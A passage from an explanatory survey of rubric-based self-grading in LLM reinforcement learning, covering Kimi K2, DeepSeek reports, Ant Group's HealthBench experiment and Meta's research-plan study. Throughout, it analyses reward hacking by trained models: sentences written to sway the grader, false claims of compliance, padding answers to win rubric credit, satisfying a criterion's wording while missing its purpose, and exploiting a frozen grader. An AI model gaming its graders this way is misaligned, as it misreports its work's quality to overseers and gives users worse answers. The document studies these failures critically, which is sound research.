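The 2024 loop ran for a few rounds on research models, but by the end of that year self-grading had also been used to train a publicly released model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reports in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the model gave itself feedback on open-ended questions by voting over several of its own judgments. DeepSeek tested these judgments on RewardBench, the collection of answer pairs with known preferences. Single judgments scored 87.0 out of 100 on average, about the same as the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4o (86.7), and a vote of six raised this to 89.6. Voting helped most on reasoning, where the score rose from 84.3 to 89.2, and made no difference on ordinary chat. However, RewardBench contains other models' answers, so these scores don't measure how well DeepSeek-V3 judged its own.

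Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used a more elaborate version to train Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) explains most of the steps. In mathematics and programming, Moonshot rewarded K2 for results that a program could check. For creative writing and open-ended questions, it used what it calls a self-critique rubric reward.

### Comparing answers in pairs

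K2 writes a group of answers to a prompt, then acts as critic and ranks them by comparing two at a time against a set of rubrics. Moonshot does not give the formula that turns the ranking into a reward. One natural choice is the share of comparisons an answer wins, which Motwani and colleagues used for fiction.

The update then minimises the following loss, averaged over the answers in the group:

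$$\left(r_i - \bar r - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^2$$

Here r_i is the reward of answer y_i, r̄ is the group's average reward, and π_old is the version of the model that wrote the answers. The loss is zero when the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one equals (r_i − r̄)/τ. If τ were 0.1, for example, training would push an answer whose reward is 0.2 above the average toward being about 7.4 times as likely as before. A larger τ would keep the model closer to its old version. Unlike GRPO, this method does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the size of the reward differences matters.

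A grader that writes out its verdicts can compare two answers or score them one at a time, for example "3 out of 5". *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, includes both kinds of grader. The table assumes a grader that makes no mistakes and shows how the choice affects two invented groups of four answers, one with large differences in quality and one with almost none.

| Rank in group | Score, answers far apart | Share of comparisons won | Score, answers nearly equal | Share of comparisons won |
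|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Last | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

With scores as rewards, K2's algorithm would hardly react to the second group, because no answer is more than 0.015 from the average. With shares of wins as rewards, it would react to both groups equally strongly. This is useful when all the answers are good and a coarse scale would give them the same mark. But a real grader often misranks answers that are this close in quality, and the algorithm would then reinforce those errors as strongly as correct rankings.

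A grader that compares answers and picks winners can't inflate its scores as the one in the meta-judge experiment did. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward, which is the share of comparisons won, is always one half. Because this average stays the same however much the answers improve, developers need another measure of progress. The grader's preferences can still drift, for instance towards longer or more confident answers, and the average reward wouldn't show this.

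Comparing answers in pairs can also require more grading than scoring them individually. Scoring each answer in a group of 16 once against a whole rubric takes 16 gradings. Comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, or 240 if the grader sees each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer it reads first.

### What the rubrics contain

K2's critic applies three groups of rubrics. The core rubrics express the values that Moonshot wants in its assistant, and there are three of them:

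- **Clarity and relevance:** the answer is succinct, addresses what the user wants, avoids long lists, and gives a single clear choice where the user expects one.
- **Conversational fluency and engagement:** the answer keeps the dialogue natural, offers relevant observations, uses follow-up questions sparingly, and suits its tone to the situation.
- **Objective and grounded interaction:** the answer deals with the substance of the request, without flattering the user or commenting on the question itself.

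None of these measures whether the answer is true, and "grounded" here refers to tone. Accuracy so depends on the other rubrics, the critic's own judgment, and other parts of the training, including a separate judge that looks for factual claims that the context doesn't support.

The prescriptive rubrics are meant to block reward hacking. Moonshot lists two. An answer must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not contain any sentence explaining why the answer is good or how it fulfils the request. The second rule targets text written for the grader. A sentence such as "this reply covers every warning sign you need" gives the worried son or daughter no information, but it may lead a grader to credit the reply with meeting a criterion it fails. This raises the grader's false-credit rate for answers written in that style. For tasks that test instruction-following,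 Moonshot added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have complied.

Such prohibitions are easy to apply, but they only cover tricks that the developers have already noticed. Moonshot handled one of these tricks, padding, outside the rubrics by setting a maximum length for each type of task. The training procedure cuts off and penalises any answer that exceeds it.

Moonshot's data team wrote the remaining rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. These rubrics most resemble the prompt-specific criteria in HealthBench, and they are probably the main way human knowledge of a task reaches the critic.

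The rubrics do not have fixed point values. Moonshot can make some of them mandatory, but otherwise K2 "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors". Moonshot presents this as an advantage because the critic can adapt as the model changes. However, part of the grading standard is then in the weights of the model being trained, where nobody can read it, and training can change that standard even if the written rubrics stay the same.

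### Weaknesses that Moonshot admits

In an appendix to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even where the question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. It attributes this to prescriptive rules that penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and to core rubrics that reward a single decisive answer when the user asks for a recommendation. As a result, K2 may overstate its certainty. Moonshot suggests that future versions could treat uncertainty in a more fine-grained way.

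The two prescriptive rules in the appendix do not mention hedging, so either the rules used in training went further than these or the critic applied them more broadly than their wording requires. In either case, the problem is in the rubrics, because a grader that applied them perfectly would still prefer the confident answer. A more accurate critic could therefore make K2 more overconfident.

The problem would be serious in medicine. If a user asks about their father's tight chest, an honest assistant has to explain that the cause could be trivial or life-threatening and that only an examination can determine which. A reply that names one cause and one remedy is shorter and more decisive. The critic would penalize that reply only if it had a rubric written for the case or applied its own medical judgment.

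### How Moonshot trains the critic and keeps it up to date

K2 first learned to grade during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. Moonshot trained it on a mixture of public and in-house preference data, meaning sets of answers with a record of which ones are better. Moonshot does not report the size of this mixture. The data served the same purpose as Yuan and colleagues' 1,630 grading examples, without which their loop barely worked.

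During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps training the critic on tasks with checkable results. For example, the current policy attempts a mathematics problem several times, a program determines which attempts reach the right result, and Moonshot uses the attempts and their results to update the critic. Moonshot does not describe the training objective, but a simple one would reward the critic for choosing a correct attempt over an incorrect one. On the Kimi website, Moonshot describes the method as using verifiable rewards to improve the estimation of non-verifiable ones.

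The step matters because the model otherwise writes the answers, ranks them and learns from its own ranking, so a mistaken preference can grow stronger with nothing to correct it. The inflated scores in the meta-judge experiment arose in a loop of this kind. Whether a solution reaches the right number does not depend on the model's preferences, so if the critic starts to favour fluent but wrong solutions, its judgments will conflict with the results.

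It also matters that the attempts come from the current policy, because training changes how the policy writes. A critic that has learned only from older answers has to judge text unlike any it was trained on. Fresh attempts expose the critic to new styles, including any new way of making a wrong solution look right.

It is less clear how far this correction extends to open-ended tasks. Some grading skills probably carry over from mathematics, such as following an argument, noticing a contradiction and distrusting a confident tone. But mathematics doesn't teach the critic to judge whether a story's ending is trite or whether a grieving user would welcome a follow-up question. A critic could therefore get better at judging proofs while its judgments of fiction drifted. Moonshot writes that the method grounds the critic's subjective judgments in verifiable data, but it does not report the critic's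 accuracy on open-ended answers before and after these updates, which would test the claim.

Moonshot also doesn't make clear whether the actor and the critic share one set of weights throughout or start out the same and become two models. It writes both that the model evaluates its own outputs and that "the critic model" is refined. Either way, the grader changes as the policy trains, so K2 is a live self-grader.

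### What K2's results can tell

Moonshot credits the whole procedure with improvements in creative writing, complex reasoning and understanding what users want, but gives no figure for its contribution. It also reports no ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect, such as training K2 without the self-critique reward. The published results compare the finished K2 with other companies' models.

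K2 had a win rate of 85.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, where a language model judges the answers. The next best model in Moonshot's comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had 72.8%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, K2 had 54.5%, behind Claude Opus 4 at 59.7%. In Moonshot's own test of open-ended questions in Chinese, K2 won 65.4% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o, tied 17.6% and lost 17.0%. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, a public site where people vote in blind comparisons, based on more than 3,000 votes.

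The large lead in creative writing suggests that the self-graded reward helped, because Moonshot designed it partly for creative writing. But Moonshot also had K2 write with more randomness early in training, to encourage varied answers in creative writing, and mixed hand-picked examples into the reinforcement learning. The competing models also differ in size, data and nearly everything else. A model trained to write in a style that one language model rates highly may also be rated highly by another, which would raise its Arena-Hard score without making its stories better. The human votes avoid this problem, but they measure the combined effect of all K2's training.

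### Later reports

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pair of models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. For tasks that are hard to check, developers have usually collected many human judgments and trained a separate reward model that outputs a single number. DeepSeek instead prepared training data with rubrics and had the policy, the model being trained, judge its own answers. The policy thus served as a generative reward model (GRM), a grader that writes out its assessment. DeepSeek writes that "the actor network", meaning the policy, "natively functions as the GRM".

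This makes V4's grader a live self-grader, and DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning to train it to grade. The company argues that the model can then apply its own reasoning to its assessments, and that a small but varied set of human annotations is enough. It does not specify how the grader is rewarded, though the annotations presumably supply at least some of the correct verdicts. They would then serve the same purpose for V4 as checkable tasks do for K2's critic. DeepSeek describes the scoring as "highly robust" and the performance as superior, but reports no measurements of the grader and does not compare it with the reward models it replaced.

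V4's later training makes the effect of self-grading still harder to isolate. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and instruction-following. It then trained one final model to imitate more than ten of them. The final model writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next word fragment towards those of the relevant specialist. Self-grading therefore influences the released model indirectly, through what the specialists learned. If a specialist learned a habit that only its own grader rated highly, the final model would tend to copy it.

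The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) indicates that Moonshot kept grading with rubrics for a later model and extended it to more tasks, but it is less clear whether the model graded its own answers. Moonshot presents K2.5's generative reward models as an extension of K2's self-critique reward. They judge the work of coding and search agents as well as conversation, on qualities such as relevance, level of detail and the appearance of the things an agent makes. Where a task also has a checkable result, the grader's assessment supplements it. To limit reward hacking, Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, so a trick that earns a high score under one rubric may not do so under the others. The report does not identify these graders as the model being trained, and for one set of visual puzzles it names the grader as the earlier model, Kimi K2.

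Shan and Shao observe that developers often document their use of rubrics only in part, as the gaps in these reports show. The reports do show that self-grading is practical at a scale far beyond the academic experiments. Two companies used it to train models with a trillion parameters or more, and DeepSeek trusted it enough to drop its separate reward models. Companies have reason to choose self-grading even if the grades are no better, because it reduces their need for human annotation and a second model. To test whether it also produces better answers, researchers need to train the same starting model on the same prompts with different graders, then have a grader that wasn't used in training judge the results.

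## Ant Group's medical experiment with a grader that keeps training

In September 2025, Ye and colleagues at Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, published an experiment close to the comparison missing from the Kimi and DeepSeek reports. They trained the same model on the same medical prompts in two ways, one with a frozen copy of the model as the grader and the other with the model grading itself as it trained. GPT-4.1, which had graded no answers during training, then scored the results.

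### How the training worked

The experiment used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. The prompts came from HealthBench Easy, the researchers' name for the 4,000 HealthBench conversations that are not in HealthBench Hard. At each step, the policy answered 32 conversations four times each, using at most 6,144 tokens (word fragments) per answer. The grader judged one criterion at a time, and conversations averaged 11 criteria, so each step required about 1,400 verdicts. Ten passes through the data take 1,250 steps and nearly 1.8 million verdicts, far more than physicians could supply.

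In the baseline run, a frozen Qwen3-32B graded all the answers. In the live runs, the grader was the policy as it stood at the start of each step, so it changed more than a thousand times. The training objective covered only the answers, not the verdicts, so each update made high-scoring answers more likely and could change the grading only as a side effect. In the 2024 meta-judge experiment, by contrast, the model trained on gradings as well.

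Ye and colleagues also left out the KL penalty, which many reinforcement learning methods use to keep the policy near the starting model. They kept only the cap on how far a single update can move the probabilities, so over hundreds of steps nothing in the objective pulled the answers or the live grader's standard back towards those of the starting model.

### Scores on HealthBench Hard

| Model | Grader during training | Score from GPT-4.1 |
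|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | – | 0.147 |
| Qwen3-32B, baseline | Frozen copy | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B, grading temperature 0.6 | Live self-grader | 0.486 |
| Qwen3-32B, grading temperature 1.0 | Live self-grader | 0.500 |
| OpenAI o3 | – | 0.32 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | – | 0.462 |

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. The baseline's grader used the recommended temperature of 0.6, so the closest comparison is between 0.446 and 0.486.

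Grading with the frozen copy raised the score by 0.299, which is 85% of the best run's total gain. Most of the improvement therefore required only a fixed grader, no stronger than the policy, with the physicians' criteria to grade by. The live grader added another 0.040 at the same temperature and 0.054 at the higher one.

Ye and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of that addition is luck. As a rough estimate, if the scores of single conversations have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible when they range from below zero to one, an average over 1,000 conversations has a standard error of about 0.013. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of at most about 0.018 if the two models tend to do well on the same conversations. The live grader's advantage of 0.040 is a little over twice that, and the difference of 0.014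 between the two live runs is less than one standard error.

This accounts only for chance variation in the test. Training also varies by chance, so a run with different random choices could have produced a different result. The two live runs partly substitute for a repeat, since Qwen3-32B grades about equally well at any temperature, and both finished above the baseline. The baseline was run only once. A live self-grader is probably better than a frozen one in this setting, but one more run of each kind could change that judgment. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a later paper that trains a smaller Qwen model on medical rubrics, is somewhat more careful with the same benchmark and reports its HealthBench Hard result as a mean and range over three evaluations.

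### Longer answers

After live training, 82.5% of the test conversations scored higher than before. HealthBench assigns each criterion to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The trained model gained most in completeness and in context awareness, which means noticing the user's circumstances or asking about them. Its communication quality fell because its answers were longer and harder to read. The conversations that did not improve appear to have more criteria about communication than the others (9.1% against 6.0%) and fewer about context (17.5% against 20.6%).

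Nobody had asked for longer answers, but the make-up of the rubrics probably encouraged them. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 76.1% of HealthBench's rubric set rewards or penalises the presence of something, while 22.5% concerns the absence of something. An extra paragraph therefore has many chances to meet another criterion, and the policy learns this in training.

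Longer answers are not necessarily padded. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher with all six model graders tested, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Yet one family of writers whose answers were 2.3 times as long as another's earned almost the same average score, 0.868 against 0.875. The paper's explanation is that a grader with a rubric gives credit for the criteria an answer covers, and longer answers usually cover more. Those answers were only a few hundred characters long, so the result may not hold for texts of several thousand words. In the Ant Group experiment, answer length reached the limit within 700 to 800 steps, but the live-graded model's score kept rising afterwards, so length can't fully explain the increase.

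In one example from the paper, a French speaker asks whether a tetanus booster is due every five or ten years, and whether it can wait, since there is no doctor nearby. The original model replies in four short sections and a summary. The trained model writes fifteen numbered sections and then a "final answer". The rubric gives 8 points for clarifying which part of the world the user lives in, because recommendations vary, and deducts 6 for stating a five-year rule for injuries without naming the country it applies to. On the criteria printed in the paper, the original model's answer scores −6 out of 8 and the trained model's answer scores 8 out of 8.

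The trained answer directly asks for the user's country only in its last sentence, where it offers to help find a vaccination centre. It also contradicts itself by telling people who don't know the date of their last booster to get one today if they are worried, and elsewhere to get one within five to ten days, under the label "urgent". The user had not mentioned an injury. None of the criteria penalises contradiction or length, so the answer received full marks even though many readers would find it worse in these respects.

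In another example, an Italian speaker typed a few keywords about how ultrasound and hormone treatment in IVF differ between Italy and the United States. Both models' answers missed the 5 points for explaining that treatment is broadly similar in the two countries, and both lost 3 points for discussing differences of jurisdiction. The trained model's answer lost another 5 points for a table too wide for a phone, so it scored −1.6, while the original model's answer scored −0.6.

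That difference affects the HealthBench score because HealthBench clips only the average over all conversations, while the training reward clips each answer's score separately. On a training prompt, both answers would have received 0, so the wide table would not have lowered the reward. Clipping means that style penalties have no effect on answers that are already bad, which may have contributed to the fall in communication quality.

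### Time and hardware

The practical case for the live self-grader is stronger than the case based on its scores. Ye and colleagues measured how long a training step took near the start and end of each run.

| | Frozen grader | Live self-grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in use | 64 | 32 |
| Seconds per step, steps 0–40 | 390 | 254 |
| Seconds of that spent on grading | 254 | 130 |
| Seconds per step, steps 1205–1245 | 510 | 381 |
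| Seconds of that spent on grading | 285 | 138 |

Steps were 25% to 35% shorter with the live grader than with the frozen one, and they ran on half as many GPUs, the processors that run the model. A step used 2.3 GPU-hours instead of 6.9 at the beginning of training and 3.4 instead of 9.1 at the end, or about a third as much computing.

Half of the baseline's GPUs only graded, so they sat idle while the policy wrote its answers and updated its weights. The live self-grader used the same 32 GPUs for everything, which explains why it needed less hardware. Sharing GPUs doesn't explain why grading took half as long, since 32 GPUs did the grading in both cases. That difference must come partly from the software, and the researchers caution that the gains depend on their implementation. A frozen copy could also take turns with the policy on shared GPUs, though it would need some extra memory or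 loading time, so frozen self-grading could achieve part of the saving too.

### Lenient grading

In the comparison of graders by Ye and colleagues described earlier, the untrained Qwen3-32B gave its own answers a score of 0.288, while Kimi K2 gave them 0.250 and GPT-4.1, the reference grader, gave them 0.147. Training with Qwen3-32B as the grader tripled the score from GPT-4.1, even though Qwen3-32B had initially scored its own answers about twice as high as GPT-4.1 did.

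The earlier formula for grading errors helps to explain this. A simplified version assumes that GPT-4.1 is always right, that all criteria are positive and that Qwen3-32B recognises every criterion an answer meets. Qwen3-32B would then have to give false credit for about 17% of the points that answers fail to earn in order to turn 0.147 into 0.288. For Kimi K2, the figure is 12%. If the 17% rate were the same for every answer, GRPO would largely cancel its effect.

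A uniformly lenient grader would inflate scores but understate progress. At a false-credit rate of 17%, it would record a true score of 0.446 as about 0.54, and a real gain of 0.30 as about 0.25.

The same argument applies to a live grader whose leniency changes during training. The same version of the model grades all four answers to a prompt, so a grader that is more generous at step 600 than at step 200 distorts the reward curve but not the advantages. Leniency itself would do harm only if it pushed most answers to the maximum score, leaving no differences between them to compare.

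The effect is different when a grader's leniency depends on the answer. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a failure called vacuous credit, in which a grader gives a high score on a criterion although the answer contains nothing the criterion requires. For example, this might happen for 17% of the missing points in short answers and 27% in long ones, because long answers more often touch on the right topic. A long answer with a true score of 0.2 would then receive 0.42 on average, the same as a short answer with a true score of 0.3. The policy would learn to write longer answers even when the added length made them worse.

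The averages of 0.288, 0.250 and 0.147 don't show whether Qwen3-32B's leniency is of this kind. Finding out would require an answer-by-answer comparison that separates long answers from short ones. The best available evidence is that GPT-4.1's scores rose along with those of the two lenient graders. If the policy had only learned to trigger its own grader's mistakes, GPT-4.1's scores would have levelled off early, unless GPT-4.1 makes the same mistakes. It might, because its agreement with physicians is also far from perfect.

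### Did the grader improve?

Ye and colleagues claim that the trained model also became a better grader, though nothing in the training rewarded good grading. After the run with the frozen grader, the policy's macro-F1 as a grader had risen from 0.670 to 0.675 when it reasoned before giving a verdict, and from 0.660 to 0.664 when it did not. In the live run, macro-F1 rose and fell with answer length. The researchers describe a virtuous cycle in which training improves the grader and the better grader improves the training. The live-trained model graded better than the original in most of HealthBench's themes. In global health and in responding under uncertainty, it agreed with the physicians' verdicts more closely than the physicians agreed with each other on average.

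The measured change is probably real. When the researchers ran the original Qwen3-32B as a grader at six different temperatures, its macro-F1 stayed between 0.6677 and 0.6707, a range of 0.003. The rise of 0.005 is larger than that, and a similar rise appears in both modes.

The gain is nonetheless very small, closing about an eighth of the distance to GPT-4.1's 0.709, and verdicts of this kind are unstable. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine and had pairs of physicians judge the same answers. Paired physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, and repeating the automated grading changed 7.3% of its verdicts. The Ant Group figures are therefore good evidence that 1,250 steps of training did not damage the model's grading, but weak evidence that it became a noticeably better grader.

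The correlation between answer length and grading accuracy doesn't establish the virtuous cycle, because a third change could cause both. For instance, the model may learn to work through medical questions at greater length, both when it writes answers and when it checks them. The same study also has evidence against the other half of the cycle, in which better grading leads to better answers. When the researchers raised the grader's macro-F1 by adding GPT-4.1's verdicts to the training data, Qwen3-32B's answers got worse. Mixing two training goals may have caused this, as the researchers suspect, but the live grader's advantage over the frozen one still has no tested explanation. Another possible explanation is that a grader that keeps changing is harder to exploit.

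A more basic problem is that the macro-F1 test uses a fixed set of answers that existed before the training, whereas the live grader had to judge the policy's new answers, which were far longer and had been shaped by training to satisfy rubrics. A grader that is accurate on the first set may not be accurate on the second. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians applied the same rubrics to answers from many models. The macro-F1 between the groups was below 0.6 in 5% to 7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If physicians' agreement depends this much on which model wrote the answer, a model grader's accuracy probably does too. A direct test would compare physicians' verdicts on a sample of the trained policy's answers with those of the original and final graders.

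### Semantic drift

Shan and Shao have a name for what such a test would look for. In their survey of rubric-guided training, semantic drift means that a criterion's meaning shifts during training although its wording stays the same. They give three causes:

- The answers change. "Factual accuracy" calls for different checks when most answers are correct than when most are wrong.
- The policy learns to satisfy the wording of a criterion while missing its purpose.
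- The grader changes, so the same words lead to different verdicts on the same answer.

A frozen grader prevents only the last of these. In the tetanus answer, the policy seems to have satisfied only the wording of the rubric criterion. Whoever wrote the criterion presumably wanted the model to find out where the user lives before giving advice, but a question at the end of fifteen sections of advice earns the same 8 points.

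The survey also proposes a way to measure drift. At the start of training, the grader applies a criterion c to a fixed collection of answers y to prompts x, and it does so again after t rounds:

$$\text{Drift}(c,t) = 1 - \mathrm{corr}\big(s_t(c,x,y),\; s_0(c,x,y)\big)$$

Here s₀ and s_t are the grader's scores at the start and at round t, and corr is their correlation. Drift is 0 if the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are uncorrelated. For example, if the original grader credits 40 of 100 answers and a later version credits those 40 and another 20, the correlation is 0.67 and the drift is 0.33.

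That number measures change in the grader, whether good or bad. If the 20 additional answers deserved the credit, the grader has become more accurate, but the formula still counts this as drift. With numerical scores, by contrast, a grader that adds the same amount to every score has a drift of 0. That would be fine for GRPO, but it would hide inflation of the kind seen in the meta-judge experiment.

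Shan and Shao suggest anchoring the scores to human verdicts or to a strong grader that never changes. Macro-F1 on HealthBench does roughly this with physicians' verdicts, and by that measure the live grader did not drift far on old answers. Both measures use a fixed collection, so neither detects a grader that fails only on the new kinds of text the policy has learned to write. The survey presents semantic drift as a synthesis of existing literature and the formula as a proposal that nobody has yet validated.

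### One model and one benchmark

The baseline is also a form of self-grading, with the same model and rubrics, so the difference between 0.446 and 0.486 measures the effect of updating the grader. No run used a stronger model, such as GPT-4.1 or Kimi K2, to grade the policy's answers during training, so the results can't show whether such a grader would have produced a better model.

The 4,000 training conversations and the 1,000 test conversations in HealthBench Hard also come from the same project, with rubrics in the same style. A policy can learn what the physicians who wrote the rubrics tend to ask for, such as a question about the user's country or a list of warning signs. Much of this will be good medical practice, but learning it will raise the score on this test more than it improves answers elsewhere. Ye and colleagues found that 4,000 synthetic conversations modelled on the training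 set helped less than the originals. They attribute this to lower data quality, but it would also happen if some of the gain were specific to HealthBench.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company NAVER, describes a medical model similar in size to Ant Group's that outscored much larger models on HealthBench Hard. KMed-31B scored 51.5 out of 100, against 42.3 for Claude Opus 5 and 36.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader was GPT-5-mini, so these scores can't be compared with Ant Group's. On JAMA Clinical Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions about published cases, KMed-31B answered 77.9% correctly, against 88.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 87.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A small model can thus lead on HealthBench Hard and still be well behind in diagnosing difficult cases, which affects how to read Ant Group's claim of having surpassed GPT-5.

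Rubric training can also reduce a model's knowledge. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* cites a *ConRub-Med* result for Qwen3-32B, the model Ant Group also started from. Rubric-based reinforcement learning raised its HealthBench Hard score from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered its accuracy on MedXpertQA Text, a set of difficult examination questions, from 22.4% to 17.6%. Ye and colleagues tested their models only on HealthBench, so they would not have noticed a similar loss. They say their main limitation is that they used only one medical benchmark, and they expect the method to work for other open-ended tasks.

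## Meta's research-plan experiment with a frozen grader

Three months after Ant Group's study, researchers at Meta published *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which was not limited to medicine. They trained a model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the grader, and then asked machine-learning experts to compare plans from before and after training. A research plan sets out the methods and experiments for answering a scientific question. It has no answer key, and carrying one out to test it is slow, expensive and, in medicine, potentially unsafe. The researchers also monitored training with a stronger grader, which shows roughly when the policy began to exploit the frozen one.

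### Turning papers into goals and rubrics

Language models produced the training examples from published papers. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, read each paper and picked up to three ideas it judged to be new. For each idea, it wrote a research goal describing the problem the scientists had faced, 15 criteria for a good plan, and a reference solution based on what the scientists did. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then cut the criteria to ten and chose the best example from each paper. The instructions ruled out criteria about experimental results, which nobody could know in advance, and about minor details that another valid approach might lack.

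The machine-learning set has 6,872 training goals from papers accepted at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. A second set covers arXiv preprints in eight subjects, and a third covers medical papers. The researchers trained a separate model on each set. The arXiv test goals come from August and September 2025, after the models in the study were released, so those models can't have seen the papers before.

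One goal is to develop an automated way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Five of its ten criteria repeat requirements already in the goal, such as requiring no manual work. The other five come from the paper, such as a rule that revision should stop once consecutive versions of the documentation are similar enough.

Criteria drawn from the paper give the grader knowledge that the policy lacks, but criteria that repeat the goal do not. In *PaperGym*, a later project on research plans, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that 11.9% to 34.1% of the criteria in existing datasets could be inferred from the question alone. They warn that a policy can then earn reward by paraphrasing the question, and they count Meta's method among those that draw the question and the criteria from the same content. They instead based each question on a paper's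 goal and background, and the reference answer on its methods and experiments, which reduced the share to 3.7%. Criteria that repeat the goal are still useful if the policy tends to ignore what it was asked to do, as the experts in Meta's study noticed the untrained model sometimes did.

### How the frozen copy grades a plan

The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. It received only the research goal. The grader also received the ten criteria and the reference solution, with a note that a plan could differ from the reference if the differences were justified.

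The grader first lists the plan's weaknesses. It then takes the criteria one by one, finds the part of the plan that deals with each, and checks that part against seven general guidelines:

- it covers everything the criterion asks for
- it explains in detail how to do it
- it has no overlooked flaws
- it gives convincing reasons for the approach
- it is efficient in cost and effort
- it raises no ethical problems
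- it is consistent with the rest of the plan

For each criterion, the grader names the guidelines that the plan violates, and the criterion counts as met only if the plan violates none. A plan that ignores a criterion violates all seven guidelines.

This procedure is deliberately strict because Goel and colleagues found that models they could run on their own hardware were often too lenient when they graded the criteria directly. Asking for weaknesses first made the grader stricter and brought its verdicts closer to those of Claude Sonnet 4. The seven guidelines make grading stricter still. If part of a plan had a 90% chance of passing each guideline, independently of the others, it would pass all seven 48% of the time.

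The reward is the share of criteria met, minus a penalty for breaking the format:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{criteria met}}{10} - \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required tags}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In early experiments without a limit, plans became much longer, as answers did in the Ant Group experiment. The 750-word limit applies only to the final plan, so the model can reason at length before writing it. The penalty makes exceeding the limit pointless. A plan that met eight criteria in 800 words would receive −0.2, less than a short plan that met none. The untrained model already followed the format more than 99% of the time, so the rule mainly kept training from making its plans longer.

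The rest of the method was GRPO with eight plans per goal and, as in the Ant Group experiment, no KL penalty.

### What the experts preferred

For the human study, 25 experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared plans for 100 machine-learning goals. Three experts judged each goal, at 45 minutes per judgement, or 225 hours in total. After discovering that an annotator in a pilot was using a language model, the researchers hid instructions in white text in the guidelines, which could expose anyone who pasted the guidelines into a chatbot.

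The experts gave the trained model's plan the higher overall score in 70.0% of judgements, with a margin of 5.3 points. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. The experts also compared the plans on five qualities.

| Quality | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
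| Sound and thorough | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless steps | 36.4% |

The trained model therefore wrote plans that were more complete and rigorous, but also harder to follow and needlessly complicated. Ant Group's model also gained completeness and lost clarity, even though Meta had a strict length limit.

Goel and colleagues also report that the trained model won 31 of the 33 goals on which the three experts agreed. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model on every goal, we would expect about 34 unanimous wins and 3 unanimous losses. The result therefore confirms the overall preference but is not evidence that the experts agreed about which particular plans were better.

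After comparing the plans, the experts rated each rubric criterion from 1 to 5. They gave 84% of the criteria at least a 4, meaning that a good plan would probably need to satisfy them. This is encouraging, since no human wrote or checked the criteria before training. However, the ratings don't show whether ten such criteria together cover what matters in a plan, and the low marks for feasibility suggest a gap.

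The 2026 conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds a comparison with a much larger model, xAI's Grok-4-Thinking. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to Grok's for 59.6% of goals.

### Medical and arXiv goals

Experts judged only the machine-learning plans. For the other fields, the evidence comes from a jury of three models, GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which graded the plans by the same procedure as the training grader. The table gives the jury's average scores for the model trained on each field, then the results of a separate test in which each juror compared the two plans directly.

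| Goals | Criteria met before training | After training | Relative gain | GPT-5 prefers trained | Gemini prefers trained | Claude prefers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 25.6% | 31.4% | 23% | 62.2% | 80.0% | 51.8% |
| Medical | 39.6% | 45.0% | 14% | 60.7% | 69.1% | 28.5% |
| arXiv | 27.3% | 30.6% | 12% | 55.9% | 64.8% | 29.3% |

The paper reports the gain as 12–22% in the abstract and 10–15% in the body. The three jurors' separate scores explain most of the difference. The abstract's range covers all three fields, apart from rounding, while the body's range fits only medicine and arXiv.

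Relative gains also depend on how strict the grader is. The experts also marked criteria as met or unmet, and the share they marked as met rose from 73.8% to 79.8%. This increase of six percentage points is almost the same as the jury's, but the relative gain is only 8% because the experts gave far more credit to begin with. The individual models agreed with the experts on 89% to 98% of the criteria the experts considered unmet, but on only 22% to 49% of those they considered met.

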